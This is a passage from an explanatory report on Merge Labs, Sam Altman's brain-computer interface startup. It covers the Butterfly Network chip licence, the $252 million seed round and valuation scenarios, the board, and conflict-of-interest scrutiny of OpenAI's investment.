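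Norman in effect answered this in the same article, although he was not replying to a critic, when he said that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", because the technologies that restore lost functions today will eventually create new ones. This is convincing as engineering, since a decoder that lets a paralysed person type could let anyone type. The argument is weaker in medicine, where doctors weigh risks against benefits. Someone who cannot speak may have good reason to accept an opening in the skull and an experimental gene therapy, but a healthy person who wants faster access to a chatbot has much less to gain from the same risks. Success with patients would therefore not by itself make the device suitable for the public.

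Convergent Research, which had launched Forest Neurotech, said that Forest would continue as a nonprofit. Norman and Aflalo had pursued the medical side there. The "spin-out" that WIRED had reported in December therefore did not turn Forest itself into a business, but all three of Forest's founders went on to start companies.

### The agreement with Butterfly Network

The clearest addition to the January statements came on 1 September 2026, when Merge Labs and Butterfly Network announced a multi-year licensing agreement. According to Butterfly Network (2026), Merge Labs will get access to Butterfly's Poseidon family of ultrasound chips to develop BCIs. The chips send and receive sound using tiny vibrating mechanical parts made together with the electronics. Conventional probes use crystals instead and are harder to miniaturize.

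Merge Labs will pay licence fees, some upfront and some when it reaches agreed milestones. It will also pay for access to the technology and has committed to buying hardware. Butterfly Network expects royalties if products reach the market. The release gives no amounts, but when Butterfly announced its 2023 agreement with Forest, it put the milestone payments at $20 million and described the goal as an "implanted, whole-brain neural interface".

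In January, ultrasound was the first path the founders were exploring, and they could have dropped it with little loss. By September the company had signed a contract for it, chosen a type of chip and promised to buy hardware. The release also shows that Merge Labs intends to build custom systems on top of Butterfly's product. Aflalo said the goal was "the fastest and safest path to building the best technology possible", with research on applications along the way.

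The agreement gives less detail on the disputed points. The release promises "less-invasive" ways to connect with the brain but does not specify whether the chips will sit under the skull or outside it. It does not mention proteins or gene therapy, and it sets no date for a human trial. Butterfly's 2023 wording suggests an implant, but it referred to a different customer's project, and Merge Labs has not adopted it.

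The contract requires Merge Labs to use Butterfly Network as its only partner for this kind of chip, but allows Butterfly to license its technology to others in the field. Butterfly did so within about five weeks, when Bridge Neurotech announced its own licence.

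## Who paid for Merge Labs and who controls it

Merge Labs raised $252 million in its seed round, just above the $250 million target that unnamed sources had given in August. Bloomberg's reporter and Core Memory both published the $252 million figure on launch day after interviewing founders. OpenAI's announcement gave no amount. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) notes that TechCrunch's source put the round at $250 million, which is probably the same figure rounded.

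Neuralink was the only major BCI company that had raised more in a single round, according to PitchBook data that Swetlitz cites. Merge Labs had fewer than 50 employees at the time, so it raised more than $5 million per employee. The company said it had no immediate plans to raise more.

### Bain Capital led the round, but OpenAI paid the most

An OpenAI spokesperson told Swetlitz that the investment firm Bain Capital had led the round and that OpenAI was the largest investor. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms that the other investors accept, but it doesn't have to contribute the most money. Several outlets confused the two roles. Hypebeast and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces* both called OpenAI the lead investor. OpenAI wrote only that it was "participating".

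The spokesperson is the better source, although OpenAI looks better if an outsider set the price of a company that its own chief executive helped found. But the spokesperson also conceded that OpenAI had put in the most money, which does not help OpenAI's case.

Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game company Valve, also invested. He has his own brain technology company, Starfish Neuroscience. Sourcery's newsletter article *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell* attributes Bain's investment to Bain Capital Ventures, the firm's venture capital arm. Alicia Shapiro's *OpenAI Invests in Merge Labs to Advance Brain–Computer Interfaces and Human–AI Interaction* (2026) lists two smaller firms, Interface Fund and Fifty Years, among the investors, and cites a post about Merge Labs by a founding partner of Fifty Years. Shapiro wrote the article with help from ChatGPT, and it mostly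 summarizes TechCrunch's coverage.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much it invested, as The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* also notes. If the five investors named so far were the only ones, the largest investment was more than $50 million. But Core Memory mentions unnamed "others", so the largest investment could have been smaller than that.

### What an $850 million valuation would mean

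Merge Labs did not disclose its valuation. In August, unnamed people said the company hoped to be valued at $850 million. In January, according to Alicia Shapiro, a single unnamed source told TechCrunch that this was the actual valuation. The second report makes it more likely that the company got the valuation it wanted, but neither Merge Labs nor OpenAI has confirmed the figure.

Even if the $850 million valuation is right, it may or may not include the new $252 million. If it does (a post-money valuation), the new investors' share is about 30% (252 ÷ 850). If it doesn't (a pre-money valuation), the company is worth $1,102 million after the round and their share is about 23% (252 ÷ 1,102).

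| | If $850 million is post-money | If $850 million is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $598 million | $850 million |
| Value after the new money | $850 million | $1,102 million |
| New investors' share | 29.6% | 22.9% |
| Everyone else's share | 70.4% | 77.1% |

The calculation assumes that all investors bought new shares at the same price. "Everyone else" means founders, employees and anyone else who already had a claim to shares.

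OpenAI owns part of the new investors' share. If it supplied half the money, it would own 14.8 percent of the company if the reported valuation is post-money, or 11.4 percent if it is pre-money. Even if it supplied all the money, it would own less than a third. OpenAI therefore did not buy a majority of Merge Labs in this round, unless the reported valuation is far too high. However, investors can also negotiate vetoes or extra votes, and the parties have not published their contract.

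### The board

At its launch Merge Labs had neither a chief executive nor a president. According to its hiring page, everyone has the title "Member of <Role> Staff", so that the best ideas win regardless of seniority. Job candidates meet the founders in the last round of interviews. The founders were evidently running the company together, but nobody has publicly explained how they settle disagreements.

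Altman is on the board in a personal capacity. The OpenAI spokesperson told Swetlitz that Altman could therefore keep the seat if he stopped being OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI itself may appoint only a board observer, who attends meetings without a vote, and in January it had not yet chosen anyone.

The number of directors is uncertain. Swetlitz, citing Merge Labs, reports in Bloomberg that the board consisted only of Altman and the "four other co-founders". But OpenAI and Core Memory each name five co-founders besides Altman, so either one founder had no seat or Bloomberg's count is wrong. According to Alicia Shapiro, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the co-founders also serve as board members, which suggests a board of six.

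Whether the board had five or six members, no investor had a seat in January, although lead investors often ask for one. Altman had one vote. On a board of six, he, Blania and Herbig, who know each other from Tools for Humanity, would have had as many votes as the three scientists. On a board of five, one of these groups would have had a majority.

Sourcery also reports that Merge Labs is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' financial interests. The newsletter gives no source for this, and the launch statements from OpenAI and the founders do not confirm it. The company's incorporation papers would show whether it is correct.

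### The founders' other jobs

At least four of the six founders kept another job. Altman still runs OpenAI. Blania and Herbig said they would stay at Tools for Humanity, where Blania is chief executive and Herbig leads product and engineering. Mikhail Shapiro planned to keep teaching at Caltech. Alicia Shapiro reported these plans, citing posts by Blania and Herbig on X. Foresight Institute's undated profile *Alex Blania* also lists his roles at both Merge Labs and Tools for Humanity.

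It is less clear whether Norman kept his job at Forest Neurotech. In January, Sourcery described him as still its chief executive, but wrote that Aflalo had been its chief scientific officer "prior to Merge Labs". Merge Labs said only that it would keep a "wonderful working relationship" with Forest. If Norman did stay, Aflalo was the only founder without a known second job when Merge Labs started.

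### The conflict of interest

Critics object that OpenAI's money raises the value of a company that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, helped found. When a company sells new shares, its founders want a high price so that they give up less of the company for the same money, while investors want a low price. Altman was a founder of Merge Labs, which was selling the shares, and also the chief executive of OpenAI, the largest buyer.

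The objection also applies to help other than money. Alicia Shapiro reports TechCrunch's argument that Merge Labs could become a "remote control" for OpenAI's software. If it succeeded, more people would use OpenAI's products, which is a legitimate business reason to invest. But OpenAI would also be providing tools and resources to a startup that Altman co-founded. The two companies have agreed to work together on scientific foundation models, and SiliconANGLE suggests that Merge Labs could ask OpenAI to train a model on clinical data. Neither company has disclosed whether Merge Labs pays for such work.

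Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). This makes the problem worse, because he would not lose money directly as an OpenAI shareholder if OpenAI overpaid for its shares in Merge Labs. He would, however, gain from the high price if he owned part of Merge Labs.

In its announcement, OpenAI addressed Altman's role only by describing him as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". That does not answer the objection, which is that he has a private interest in a company OpenAI is funding.

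A better reply is that Bain Capital was also a buyer and had no obvious reason to overpay for Altman's benefit. If Bain negotiated the price, OpenAI probably did not pay much more than an outsider would have. But the company was already seeking $850 million in August, when sources at the time expected much of the money to come from OpenAI and did not mention Bain. Bain may have found the price acceptable partly because OpenAI was going to invest and share its technology.

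Supporters of such connections say a founder with several linked companies can innovate faster and plan further ahead, according to Alicia Shapiro, who compares Altman's companies with Musk's, including Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI. If they are right, that is a reason for OpenAI and Merge Labs to cooperate, but it does not show that the terms were fair to OpenAI.

### Two unconfirmed claims about Altman and OpenAI's board

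The objection would be much weaker if Altman held no shares in Merge Labs, or if OpenAI's board had reviewed the investment without him. Both points are unconfirmed. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention either, and the spokesperson's remarks in Swetlitz's story cover Altman's board seat but not his shares or any review.

The claim about shares may have started as a misunderstanding. The Financial Times' sources said in August that Altman would not invest, and SiliconANGLE repeated this at the launch. But founders usually receive shares for little or no money when they set up a company, so a founder can own a large part of it without investing. People may also have confused Altman's lack of direct equity in OpenAI with a lack of equity in Merge Labs.

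Nobody has reported how the founders divided the shares or whether Altman received any. To illustrate the scale, if the six founders had split equally all the shares the new investors did not buy, each founder's stake would be worth about $100 million if the valuation was post-money, or $142 million if it was pre-money. Employees' shares would reduce these amounts.

OpenAI has an audit committee that could have reviewed the Merge Labs deal. After Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, a new board set up the committee to examine possible conflicts involving directors and officers, according to press reports cited by the House Oversight Committee (2026) in a letter to Altman. The House committee also wrote that OpenAI had disclosed no details of this work. The audit committee's existence makes a review of the deal plausible but doesn't show that one took place.

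Altman's testimony about other deals suggests what a review might have involved. In May 2026 he told a court that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, a nuclear fusion company he had invested in, and had vouched for the deal. When the companies signed an agreement in 2024, he was "recused from it on both sides", Reuters reports. He also supported the Merge Labs deal, telling reporters in August 2025 that he would like it to happen. He may have recused himself from the final decision afterwards, as he did with Helion, but neither he nor OpenAI is on record as saying so.

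### The inquiries of May 2026

The House Oversight Committee scrutinized Altman's investments in a letter dated 8 May 2026 and signed by its chairman, James Comer. The letter's main example is Helion, and it does not name Merge Labs. It cites reports that Altman put $375 million into Helion in 2021 and later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million, at a price that would have raised Helion's valuation more than sixfold.

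The committee is investigating whether money from nonprofits has artificially inflated the value of startups in which an executive may hold an interest, a general question that resembles the objection to the Merge Labs deal. Its letter asked for a briefing and for all documents since 2015 about OpenAI's audit committee and conflict-of-interest policies, by 22 May. If the audit committee reviewed the investment in Merge Labs, the request would cover its papers.

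The comparison with Helion is limited for two reasons. Helion already had a valuation that a new deal could multiply, whereas the seed round was Merge Labs' first substantial sale of shares. According to SiliconANGLE, the investor in Merge Labs was OpenAI Group PBC, which is OpenAI's business arm, not the nonprofit. The committee's concern about charitable donations therefore applies less directly, although the question of whether Altman benefited remains the same.

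Four days after the letter, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The list did not include Merge Labs. Reuters reports that the holdings were worth more than $2 billion on 31 December 2025, including $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

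Altman may have owned part of Merge Labs even though the company was not on the list. The list covered only companies that had already dealt with OpenAI, and it gave values for a date 15 days before OpenAI announced its investment. Merge Labs could have been missing because Altman had no shares or because the deal came too late to count.

On the same day, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to scrutinize OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions", according to Reuters, whose report does not connect their request with Merge Labs.

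### OpenAI's prospectus

The missing figures could still come out when OpenAI goes public. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed the papers for its share sale, according to the Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). A confidential filing lets the SEC review a draft before investors see it. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) also calls the filing confidential, although its headline could suggest that the contents were already public. Chang expects closer scrutiny of Altman's investments to follow.

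OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees on 19 August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027, if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). As of early December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have published its prospectus, so the document cannot yet serve as a source for the amount invested in Merge Labs. OpenAI must publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

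Even then the prospectus may not give the amount. US rules require a company to describe deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, including the sum involved and the approximate value of that person's interest. The company doesn't have to do this if the interest comes only from a seat on the other company's board, a stake of less than 10 percent, or both. The stakes of OpenAI's other insiders count towards the 10 percent. If Altman held an equal sixth of the shares left after the seed round, he would own 12 or 13 percent of Merge Labs, but employees' shares could bring that below 10. OpenAI might therefore be able to leave the deal out of this part of the prospectus even if Altman's stake is valuable.
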